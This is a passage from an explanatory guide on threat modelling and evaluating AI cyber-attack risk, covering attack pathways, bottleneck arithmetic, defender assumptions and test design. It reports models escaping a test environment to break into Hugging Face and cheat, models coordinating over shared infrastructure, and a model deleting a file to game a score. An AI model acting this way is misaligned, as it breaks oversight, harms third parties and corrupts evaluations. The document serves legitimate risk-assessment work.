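All of these baselines require an actor who would still exist without the AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment, broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS notes that people may have supplied the underlying objectives. But no person was trying to break into Hugging Face, so there is nobody whose chance of success without the models could serve as a baseline. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported was also highly automated, but its operators wanted to spy and could have tried with other tools, so a baseline exists.

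Evaluators can still compare an AI actor with human experts, but that comparison measures how hard a task is, not how much risk the system adds. A system that takes twice as long as an expert to break into a network is still dangerous if nobody stops it first. The designer therefore has to describe the system's tools and computing power, how long it can run before someone intervenes, and how many copies can work together. The number of copies is easy to overlook, but CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training were already using shared infrastructure to coordinate weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

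The argument that attackers could use another model instead also fails if the new model might itself cause harm. Each model is a separate potential actor, so the existence of another capable one doesn't make the new one any safer. The argument is relevant to the four criminals, because a new model may add little to what they can do if an equally capable open-weight model is available.

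## Mapping the pathway to harm and finding its bottlenecks

After describing the actor, the designer works out what that actor would have to do. So far the ransom example has been a list of five steps, which doesn't show the alternative ways to complete a step. The group could enter a network using either a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. Safety engineers map steps and their alternatives as trees, and people who assess AI systems have borrowed two kinds of tree from them.

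A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward. In the ransom example, the harm is that the company pays. For that to happen, the group must have locked the data and must have a way to collect the money. These conditions are joined by an AND because both must hold. To lock the data, the group must have reached the important machines, and before that it must have entered the network. The ways of entering are joined by an OR because either the password or the flaw is enough to get in.

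An event tree starts from a first event and works forward. Suppose the group has just entered a network. It has an 80% chance of spreading to the important machines, then a 20% chance of locking the data, and a 90% chance of being paid if it does. Of every 1,000 break-ins, 200 end at the first machine, 640 reach the important machines but fail to lock anything, 16 lock the data but bring no payment, and 144 end in payment.

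The event tree draws attention to the 640. A group that already controls the important machines will probably look for another way to profit, such as copying files and threatening to publish them. A designer working backward from "the company pays to unlock its data" would have no reason to consider this. But forward maps grow quickly, and many of their branches lead to nothing worth testing.

### The cyber kill chain

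Cybersecurity has a ready-made list of steps. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, described intrusions by well-resourced groups that pursue a target for years. Working at the defence company Lockheed Martin, they divided such an intrusion into seven stages, which they called a kill chain:

1. reconnaissance, in which the intruder chooses and researches a target
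2. weaponisation, the preparation of malicious software to suit it
3. delivery of that software
4. exploitation of a flaw in the target's systems
5. installation, which gives the intruder a lasting foothold
6. command and control, a channel for directing the software from outside
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing or destroying data

An attack succeeds only if every stage in the chain succeeds, so defenders can stop it by breaking any one of them. The chain is also a convenient way to sort evidence. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) used it to organise research and incident reports on AI-assisted attacks. They found very little benchmark coverage of the stages from delivery to command and control. They also found that most incident reports describe only the final damage, which makes it hard to tell where in the chain AI helped.

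In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue over a detailed tree for one typical network. The catalogue's 14 "tactics" can describe both a simple attack by an amateur and a long one by a state. They rejected the tree because no single network represents a whole class, data at that level of detail is sparse, and experts would have to supply too many estimates.

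The tactics don't form a strict sequence, since attackers skip some and repeat others. For example, a group may spread from machine to machine several times, and later moves get easier once it has found a method. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for one probability that covers every use of a tactic within an attack. They also treat each tactic as either a success or a failure, so the model doesn't account for partial success, such as stealing half the files.

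### Choosing which pathways to map

Nobody can map every possible attack in detail. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, define a cyber scenario by its actor, its target and its type of attack. RAND's five tiers of actor, the 16 sectors on the US list of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack give 560 combinations. To choose which to map, they remove implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those that have been common in the past.

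When Murray and colleagues applied the method, they also removed near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a top state agency. Two pairs differ only in the size of the target, so that comparing them can show whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

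These filters are sensible, but they partly assume what the assessment is supposed to test. Amateurs leave power plants alone because they lack the skill to attack them, and an AI system might supply that skill. None of the nine scenarios covers that case. None covers the four untrained criminals either, because the attackers in both ransomware scenarios belong to RAND's third tier. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward historically common scenarios and defend it for a forecast of the next 12 months, in which they expect novel attacks to be a fairly small part of the risk. A designer looking further ahead should probably put some of the "implausible" combinations back.

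### When to stop splitting a step

Any step can be divided into smaller ones. "Enter the network" might become "find an employee", "write a convincing email" and "use the password". Smaller steps are easier to match to a test, because most benchmarks measure narrow abilities, and they show more precisely where an AI system would help. Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert can estimate each part and the model captures every way in which AI could affect the step. They avoid adding a step if:

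- different outcomes at that step would send the attacker down different paths
- the attack could succeed without it
- an earlier step already counts the same failure
- choosing which parts to model would introduce more error than a single estimate of the whole

Counting a failure twice is an easy mistake. Suppose an expert's estimate for locking the data already allows for the chance that the IT staff notice. Adding a separate "avoid detection" step with a 50% chance of success would then wrongly halve the overall estimated chance of success. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues sometimes don't include evasion of defences as a separate step. They also sometimes give reconnaissance a 100% chance of success, because an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack, and that failure is already reflected in the number of attempts.

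Splitting a step can also make the estimate less accurate. An expert asked how often a state gets into a network can draw on a general sense of how such attempts turn out, including those that use methods the expert couldn't list. Once the designer splits the step, only the listed methods count. Suppose the ransom group gets in 30% of the time, and the designer lists two routes with chances of 15% and 10%. Together they give 1 − 0.85 × 0.9, or 23.5%, so the model leaves out the remaining 6.5 percentage points. Analysts can add a "leak" term for routes that nobody modelled, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

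Murray and colleagues also warn that if a step is split, experts may picture different methods when they estimate its parts, so the combined estimates may not match any attack that could happen. They therefore leave "initial access" whole for the most capable states, whose methods are often unknown. They also don't split steps that nearly always succeed, since the extra detail would barely change the result.

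### Finding the bottleneck by probability

In the earlier ransom calculation the bottleneck was spreading through the network. Now send the same group against a company with a well-guarded entrance, few internal barriers and software that blocks most attempts to lock its files. The invented chances of choosing a suitable company, entering, spreading, locking the data and collecting payment are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

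0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.039

Raising a step's chance from *p* to *q* multiplies the total by *q*/*p*. An AI system that made the choice of company certain would multiply it by only 1.11. Raising entry from 0.3 to 0.6 would double it, and raising locking from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple it. Doing both would multiply the total by six, to about 0.23.

Locking is therefore the bottleneck, since making it certain would multiply the total by five. But the bottleneck isn't always where a particular AI system adds the most. If the model could raise locking only to 0.25, it would do more damage by doubling the chance of entry. Murray and colleagues use the same arithmetic to save effort. In cyber scenarios, they don't estimate uplift for a step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time, because making it certain would multiply the total by at most 1.18.

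Removing a bottleneck can make another step the bottleneck. If a new tool makes locking certain, the total rises to 0.19 and entry becomes the bottleneck. If entry becomes certain too, the total is 0.65, and no single improvement can multiply it by more than 1.25. Removing one obstacle also increases the effect of help with the others. Doubling the chance of entry originally produced about 4 extra successes per 100 attempts, but it produces 19 once locking is certain. An assessment that tests only the previous bottleneck could miss both changes.

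A second route can stop a difficult step from being a bottleneck. Suppose the group can also copy the company's files and threaten to publish them. Suppose too that this works 90% of the time and that the company is just as likely to pay. If the group can try both methods independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.9), or 0.92. The total rises to 0.18 with no help from AI. Making locking certain would now multiply the total by only 1.09, which is less than the gain from perfecting the choice of company. An inability argument based on locking would therefore be almost no evidence about the danger.

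The designer should apply the OR formula only at the step where the two routes differ, because both pass through the same entry and the same spread. Calculating each route from start to finish and then combining the totals gives 0.21 instead of 0.18, because this treats the group as if it had a fresh chance to enter for each route. The formula also overstates the danger if one alarm would stop both methods.

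Some alternatives exclude each other. Murray and colleagues give the example of a thief who can smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but can't try both without risking exposure. They model such alternatives with a separate CHOICE gate. Its chance of success is that of the option the attacker picks, so the designer has to judge how well the attacker chooses.

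Multiplying probabilities gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but the number of attacks per month can depend on other factors. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, a forecast of how AI will change the volume of attacks, focuses on "rate-limiting" steps, which become much harder the more often attackers do them. Under this model, AI significantly raises the rate of attacks only if it helps with all of these steps and defenders neither gain as much nor retaliate.

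Suppose two members of the ransom group can prepare ten attacks a month and the other two can handle ten negotiations. If a model doubles only the preparation, the group still completes ten attacks a month. To reach twenty, the model has to double both. In the probability calculation, by contrast, help with either entry or locking alone was valuable. The designer therefore needs to say whether a bottleneck limits the success of each attempt or the number of attempts.

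The same step can be a bottleneck in one scenario but not in another. For example, criminals can knock an organisation offline by flooding it with traffic. Golden Gate Institute judges that finding targets is an obstacle for criminals who attack many small organisations this way, but not for those who attack a few large ones. It had little data to support these judgements.

### Finding the bottleneck by cost

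Google DeepMind looks for the steps that consume the most resources. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is a sharp drop in the resources needed for stages that used to require scarce experts or months of work. They compare their method to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of groceries.

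Rodriguez and colleagues analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with other incident records, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing and malware. The cost figures come from a survey of only ten security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

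| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The 10% rule is generous. If an attack's cost were spread evenly over the seven stages, each would account for 14% and all would count. Eliminating the cost of a stage that accounts for 10% of the total would let an attacker with a fixed budget carry out only 1.11 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.9), the same gain as making the choice of company certain.

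Cost and probability can also identify different steps as the bottleneck. Suppose locking the data takes 5% of the ransom group's spending and entering the network takes 45%. Making entry free would let the group make 1.82 times as many attempts for the same money, while making locking free would allow only 1.05 times as many. By cost, entry is the bottleneck and locking doesn't meet the 10% rule, even though the group fails at locking four times out of five. Murray and colleagues prefer probability because it doesn't require converting time, knowledge and money into one unit. They consider the two approaches complementary, though, and account for cost when estimating the number of attempts.

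All 13 attacks also took place and became famous, so if most attackers give up at some stage, their failures are missing from the sample. The experts received detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done at each stage, so their estimates may leave out the cost of working out what to do. A Google specialist's costs are also a poor guide to those of a group with a few thousand dollars. Weaponisation, at an average of $206,700, would stop the four criminals unless they could buy or borrow someone else's software. Golden Gate Institute adds that the analysis leaves out "softer" work such as money laundering, which could be the bottleneck for criminals who want cash.

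Even so, the method helped Rodriguez and colleagues choose what to test. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges that matched the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so these scores are a poor guide to current danger. But the model did worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, which evaluators had studied most, and best at avoiding detection and attribution, which they had often overlooked.

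### Relying on expert judgement

Designers often have neither reliable probabilities nor cost estimates, so they have to ask people who know the field. The Frontier Model Forum suggests studying past catastrophes, surveying specialists, and running workshops and tabletop exercises in which participants talk through an attack stage by stage. It notes that bottlenecks can occur anywhere in the kill chain. Records of failed attempts are probably more useful for finding them than records of famous successes, since they can show where attackers got stuck.

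Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would notice a false bottleneck. They altered three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario and asked a cybersecurity expert to review the scenario, warning him that some values might be false. One alteration cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, making an easy step look like a major obstacle. The expert said he didn't expect that step to be "a significant blocker". He also questioned the other two altered values, though he called them only a little high. This is encouraging, but one expert catching large errors after a warning doesn't show that experts can rank steps of similar difficulty.

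Designers depend on judgement most heavily in biology, where there have been few attacks to learn from. Public threat models for biological attacks usually name only broad stages, such as acquisition, production and delivery. This keeps dangerous detail out of print, but an outsider who reads that "production" is the bottleneck can't tell which part of production stops people, or whether there is a way around it.

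## Stating what defenders will do

The difficulty of a step depends partly on who is trying to stop the actor, so every threat model assumes something about defence. Designers often make these assumptions without writing them down. If a test network runs software with known flaws, the designer has assumed that real targets are slow to install fixes. Defences also differ in which part of the risk calculation they affect.

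| Defence | What it changes | Assumption that is easy to make silently |
|---|---|---|
| Software fixes | Chance of entering a network | Real targets run the same versions as the test machines |
| Monitoring | Chance of spreading before someone steps in | Nobody reacts to an alarm |
| Screening of purchases | Chance of obtaining restricted materials | Suppliers sell to anyone, or always refuse |
| Policing | Number of groups and attempts | Groups can work undisturbed for months |
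| Medical response | Deaths per attack | Hospitals have enough beds and the right drugs |
| Defenders' own AI | Possibly all of the above | Defenders still use last year's tools |

A threat model for a biological attack might describe the actor in detail and then give a single casualty figure with no mention of how quickly doctors would recognise the illness, even though the figure depends on a guess about that.

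Some developers state part of what they assume. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, notes that anyone who wants a nuclear weapon faces physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and legal controls on information and equipment. Readers can check this assumption, but the one in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is harder to see. Meta includes an outcome only if its catastrophic effects are immediate or if no feasible measure could remedy them. An outbreak that a good health service could contain might therefore fall outside the framework, even though it would be catastrophic where there is no such service. Meta says it handles such harms through other internal processes.

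### The same score under two assumptions

In the earlier ransom calculation, a model that raised the chance of spreading from 10% to 40% also raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 40 a year. Suppose both percentages were measured on networks that nobody was monitoring. At a real company, the IT staff stop some of the intruders at this step. The chance of spreading with the model is then 32% (0.4 × 0.8) if they stop 20% of the intruders, and 8% (0.4 × 0.2) if they stop 80%.

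| Successful attacks per year | No defender | Staff stop 20% | Staff stop 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| With the model | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Added by the model | 30 | 24 | 6 |

At $1 million per attack, the total damage with the model is $32 million or $8 million, depending on the assumption about defenders, and the model's test score is the same in both cases. The assumption is easy to miss if the assessor reports uplift as a ratio, because the model quadruples the number of attacks in every column.

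The table also assumes that the staff stop the same share of attempts with and without the model. They might catch most slow, clumsy intruders but miss one who uses the model to finish overnight. If they stop 80% of unaided attempts and only 20% of aided ones, the number of successful attacks rises sixteenfold, from 2 to 32.

### Defended targets in developers' thresholds

Some developers specify a defended target in the threshold at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The last column below lists what each wording leaves unspecified.

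| Developer | Defence that the threshold mentions | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None, except that the vulnerabilities are "new" | How else the target protects itself |
| Anthropic | Network intrusions that are "hard-to-detect" | Who is looking, and with what tools |
| Google DeepMind | None; the test is "additional expected harm at severe scale" | All defences, although expected harm depends on them |
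| Meta | A corporate network that follows best practice, for example fully patched and with multi-factor authentication | Whether anyone monitors it |
| Microsoft | "Hardened targets", but only for expert actors at the highest level | What low-skilled actors are up against |
| OpenAI | "Reasonably hardened" targets at the High level, "hardened" ones at Critical | Where one ends and the other begins |

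(Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password.)

A model crosses the threshold later if the target is better defended. Meta's threshold assumes a target defended to best practice, so a model that could automatically break into any company with an outdated server would not necessarily cross it. The 400-employee company in the ransom example probably falls short of that standard. The Forum also finds little agreement on what "best practice" in security means, so two evaluators could build quite different test networks for the same threshold.

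Another of Meta's thresholds was the automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws "before defenders can find and patch them". This depends on how fast the model is relative to defenders, so a model could cross the threshold because defenders had slowed down.

Meta has since changed both. Its newer framework describes a target whose security practices are "typical for that class of environment", and flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. The new target is more realistic and probably easier to break into. It can also change over time, because typical companies may be better or worse protected in two years than they are today. However, one of the example capabilities Meta lists under this scenario is running intrusions in "hardened" environments without triggering detections. An assessor who tested only for that capability could clear a model that can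 break into a typical company.

Vague wording matters most when a model is close to a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level. The announcement repeats the word "hardened" without defining it, so outsiders cannot tell what defences Astra faced in the evaluations. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite would be a good opportunity to define "hardened".

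### What a test on an undefended target supports

After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack, the UK's AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

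This conclusion is narrow but still worrying, because the ransom group looks for weakly defended companies. The result also gives no reason to believe that better defences would stop the model.

A model's failure on an undefended network is usually more informative than its success, because adding defenders would rarely make the task easier. But a real company may have made a mistake that the test network didn't include, such as leaving a password in a shared folder. Failure also means little if the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities poorly.

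Evaluators might try to correct for missing defenders by reviewing the records afterwards and failing any run in which an action would have set off an alarm. This could understate what the model can do, since it wasn't told to avoid alarms. Evaluators would need to tell the model beforehand that alarms count against it.

A designer can measure a defender's effect more directly by running the same attack with and without one. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) does this with AI systems on both sides. It first establishes that the attacker can take over every machine on undefended networks, then measures the attacker's success on the same infrastructure with and without AI defenders, which use several strategies, such as guarding a chokepoint or defending each machine. The success rate with a defender divided by the rate without one is the multiplier that was invented in the ransom example. If a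 model reached the marked machine in 20 of 40 runs without a defender and in 5 of 40 with one, the multiplier would be 0.25, so the defender would have stopped 75% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The designer would still have to ask whether a typical victim has anything like that defender.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described the AI Security Institute's plans for simulated networks with defensive tools, because the usual hacking challenges represent monitoring poorly. The networks in the Mythos Preview test still lacked such tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute aims to add software that monitors individual machines, as well as staff or systems that respond in real time.

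### Whether to count defences at all

The main argument for counting defences is that risk depends on what would happen in the world, which IT staff, customs officers and hospitals all affect. Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between a hazard and a risk also depends on safeguards. A developer that treats every target as undefended may also withhold a model from people who would have used it for protection, since many of the abilities that help an attacker find a flaw help the owner fix it.

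However, developers don't control most of these defences. A hospital can postpone an update, or a supplier can stop checking its customers, without the developer finding out. If the developer has published the model's weights by then, it cannot recall them. Counting defences also lets a developer that wants to release a model lower its risk estimate just by assuming a better IT department. To prevent a similar mistake, the IAEA doesn't allow an adversary to be excluded on the grounds that existing guards would stop it. And if developers rely on hospitals' defences while hospitals rely on developers' filters, both may spend too little on protection.

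The developer's own safeguards are a somewhat different case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* judges the likelihood of severe harm using threat models that take the company's own safeguards into account. OpenAI can test and repair its filters, which it can't do for another organization's defenses, but its safeguards can still fail. When the AI system is the actor, the developer is often the first defender, and a threat model that assumed OpenAI's test environment would stay isolated would have missed the Hugging Face incident.

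Designers should probably count defences, but only after measuring what the model can do without them. They can then report the risk under a pessimistic and an optimistic assumption, as with the 32 and 8 attacks above. If a release is acceptable only under the optimistic assumption, the developer should have evidence for that assumption, and stronger evidence if the release is irreversible.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

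Any assumption about defence also has to allow for change, since defenders are getting AI systems too. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI's *Defense Factory* attributes the advantage to defenders being able to let AI agents work directly on their own code and to use the most capable models while attackers rely on weaker open-weight ones. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, puts open-weight models only a few months behind in cyber capability. He also thinks AI could favour defenders in the long run, by writing more secure code and proving mathematically that software is secure.

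Guo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, and that a coordinated effort could later tip the balance towards defenders. They found that defenders were using AI to detect threats but had not widely adopted it for prioritizing and fixing flaws.

OpenAI's claim is mostly about who has the best models, while this finding is about what defenders do with them. A calculation shows why both matter. Suppose a widely used program has 20 unknown flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of them. Attackers can use a flaw they find against a company unless defenders have also found it and the company has installed the fix. If a share *p* of companies install fixes in time, attackers can use an average of 20*x*(1 − *px*) flaws against each company.

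| Share of flaws that each side finds | Everyone installs fixes | 60% install fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 8.3 |

When everyone installs fixes, better tools on both sides first favour attackers and then defenders. When only 60% do, the second half of that story never really happens. A head start for defenders is also worth less. If defenders find 90% of the flaws and attackers 50%, the average company has 1.0 usable flaws with full installation and 4.6 with partial installation. (The model is crude. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders as long as they look first.)

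The second column depends on societal adaptation, the changes people and institutions make to limit harm from a capability once many people have it. For cyber attacks, these include installing fixes faster, replacing old systems and hiring staff. If the share of companies that install fixes in time rose from 60% to 90%, the 8.3 usable flaws would fall to 3.4 with no change in anyone's AI.

The evidence that AI helps to find flaws is fairly good. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review of 27 software projects in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. There is less evidence that fixes reach the companies that need them. Brockman had a model find 13 issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes and fix them in about an hour, but a static website is about the easiest case. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people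 for its own systems, and it cautions that marking a finding as complete does not mean anyone independently verified the fix.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others warned in an open letter that the window might last only months, as CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported. Two security executives quoted in Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions* were sceptical of the proposed response. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock pointed out that some signatories would be paid to supply the defences, but added that this doesn't make the warning wrong. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said many organisations are understaffed and underfunded. OpenAI describes its chart of the window as an illustration, not a measurement or forecast. A designer therefore shouldn't treat a defenders'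 advantage as a fact in a threat model, and certainly not as a permanent one.

### Recording an assumption so that its failure is noticed

When OpenAI accepts a risk under its governance framework, it documents its reasons, along with reasonably foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". Such a condition is useful only if it has a numerical threshold and someone checks whether that threshold has been crossed.

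The number can come from the risk calculation. Suppose the developer in the ransom example will release the model only if it expects at most 16 successful attacks a year. With the model, 40 attacks a year would succeed if the IT staff didn't intervene, so the staff have to stop at least 60% of them (40 × 0.4 = 16). If the developer currently estimates that the staff stop 80%, it might reassess when the estimate falls to 70%, which leaves some time to act before it reaches 60%.

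| Assumption | Current estimate | What to watch | Reassess if |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT staff stop intruders who try to spread | 80% | Exercises at similar companies; incident reports | Below 70% |
| Companies install critical fixes within 30 days | 75% | Scans of internet-facing systems | Below 65% |
| Open-weight models lag behind in cyber capability | 6 months | The same tests on each new open-weight model | Below 4 months |

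All these figures are invented. The open letter suggests real measures that could replace them, such as how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work.

Each entry also needs an owner and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, an assumption stays in force even when nobody collects the data, which is when it is most likely to be out of date. For an advantage that may last only months, a yearly review would be too late. The developer should also record what it will do if the assumption fails. It can tighten the filters on a model it hosts, or restrict access, while it repeats the calculation, but if the weights are published it can do little more than warn the defenders.

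## Turning pathway steps into test tasks

Before anyone can test a pathway step such as "spread through the network", the designer has to turn it into a task that is safe to run, has a clear end point and produces a result that somebody can act on.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the decision that the result will inform. They work at Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, which builds tests for governments and AI developers. In their example, an official has to decide whether to allow a system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so a nuclear scenario is unnecessary if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants. The official is also worried specifically about insiders, who can already program and know the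 target, so there is little point in testing whether the system helps with programming or with learning about the target. Gekker and colleagues choose to test the ability to move from machine to machine while running malicious code. They set the danger level at causing damage this way 10% of the time, and suggest testing against the security products that the infrastructure uses.

### The procedure

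For the spreading step in the ransom example, the derivation could go like this:

1. State what success requires. The group must control the machines that hold the company's data before anyone stops it.
2. List the sub-capabilities, leaving out any that the actor already has. The group has to work out how an unfamiliar network fits together, choose a route through it and recover when something fails.
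3. Choose a safe proxy task for each. One simulated network with a marked machine can cover all three if the evaluators record progress along the way.
4. Set the difficulty by having people attempt the task.
5. Fix the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the elicitation to suit the actor.
6. Write down what a pass or a fail would imply, before anyone runs the test.

The human reference should include two groups. Untrained people with a search engine show where the criminals start, and junior security staff show the level at which the criminals would become a more serious threat. If the untrained people reached the marked machine in 10% of attempts and the junior staff in 60%, the task would separate the two levels. If both groups succeeded 95% of the time, a high score for the model would mean little. The Frontier Model Forum adds that human results depend on whether participants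 can look things up, how long they have and what they gain by succeeding.

For elicitation, the Forum recommends keeping a version of the model that rarely refuses, since even attackers with few resources can often get around refusals. Evaluators should also distinguish failures that a better prompt or a repaired tool would fix from those that reflect a real limit of the model. People keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so the Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

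For the last item on the list, the designer might decide that if untrained volunteers using the model succeed in under 20% of attempts, the developer will treat spreading as still a bottleneck for six months. Between 20% and 60%, the developer will run a larger test. Above 60%, it will add safeguards before release. Gekker and colleagues want experts to set these cut-offs while designing the test, because once the score is known, everyone knows which cut-off would delay the release. The Forum notes that fixing the plan in advance has a drawback, because evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only when they run it. A trial run on an older model would expose many of those flaws without revealing the new model's score.

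The plan also has to include enough runs. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and finding the difficulty at which the rate falls to a preset level, such as 10%. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all of ten independent runs (0.9¹⁰), and it takes 29 runs to bring the chance of failing them all below 5%. Ten failed runs are therefore weak evidence that a model "cannot do the task."

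### Tracing the ransom example

The table applies the procedure to all five steps. The tasks are invented and harmless.

| Step | Sub-capability | Benign task | Human reference | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a company | Judge from public information who is poorly protected and able to pay | Rank 30 fictional companies from written profiles | Insurance staff who assess cyber risk | Finding the information in the first place |
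| Enter its network | Find and use a weakness in an unfamiliar system | Retrieve a hidden marker from a purpose-built practice machine | Junior security testers | Deceiving real employees |
| Spread to the machines that matter | Plan and carry out a long series of actions | Reach a marked machine in a simulated company network | Junior security testers with the same tools and hours | Staff who notice and respond |
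| Lock the data | Write software that works reliably on many different machines | Convert dummy files to a new format on 50 test machines without losing any | Junior system administrators | Security software that tries to block it; backups |
| Collect payment | Negotiate under pressure | Role-play a dispute over a late delivery | Experienced commercial negotiators | Moving the money without getting caught |

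Each row shows how much the proxy leaves out. The file conversion task measures reliability, but it doesn't test the main obstacle at a company whose software blocks most attempts to lock files. The designer could add a task for that obstacle or record the omission as a coverage gap. The step in the first row probably isn't worth testing, since the group can nearly always find a suitable company.

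### Tasks that mislead

A task can be much easier than its designer intended. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system that had to debug a program and earned points when its output matched the text of a certain file. The system deleted the file and output nothing, and received a nearly perfect score. They recommend mapping out every output that would pass, to check that none is easier to reach than the intended solution.

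Human solving times can also misstate the difficulty. Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, rates them by how quickly people solved them in competitions. Some cryptography challenges take a long time only because a computer has to try many possibilities, even though the team may have seen the method at once. Human difficulty may not match difficulty for AI models either. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), three of the four models tested solved a larger share of Cybench's hard challenges than of its medium ones. (The evidence is thin, since each of them solved just one of the eight hard challenges.)

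If a task is too hard, every model scores zero and the evaluators learn little. None of Meta's four models took over any of ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training platform. But Meta also counted intermediate steps, and supplied the answer whenever a model got stuck so that it could attempt the next step. On average, the models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps. The ransom group's members can steer the model and look for help elsewhere, so this partial score matters more for assessing that threat than the failure to take over a machine, which matters more for an AI system acting alone.

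Leaked solutions are harder to spot. Gekker and colleagues cite a case in which a model wrote out a command and its expected output, including the correct answer, without running anything. It had apparently memorised the challenge. They suggest that a rewritten task is different enough if recognising the original would be harder than solving the new version, but they admit this is difficult to check. Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up the solution, but it also makes the test less realistic, because attackers have the internet. Newly written tasks avoid this trade-off until someone publishes the answers.

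A task may also have nothing to do with the decision. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* warns that many hacking competitions include tasks that are closer to riddles than to real attacks. Evaluators have repeatedly used challenges from one such competition, CSAW, which includes a task of finding the way through a maze. A model's score on that task could make it look more or less dangerous than it is.

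### How much of the pathway to test

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three types of assessment, which differ in cost and in the conditions under which a low score is reassuring.

| Assessment | What assessors do | What a reassuring result assumes | When to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged acceptable | The earlier judgement was right, and the benchmarks would reveal any dangerous new ability | The model scores higher and may be near a threshold, or can do a new kind of thing |
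| Bottleneck | Test the abilities that experts think stop the actor | The experts chose the right steps, and attackers won't combine the model with another that has what it lacks | The model gets past every bottleneck that experts can identify |
| Threat simulation | Simulate a long stretch of the pathway, often comparing people with and without the model | The simulation resembles the real thing, and enough people took part to reveal a difference | Use the results to estimate the risk and test safeguards |

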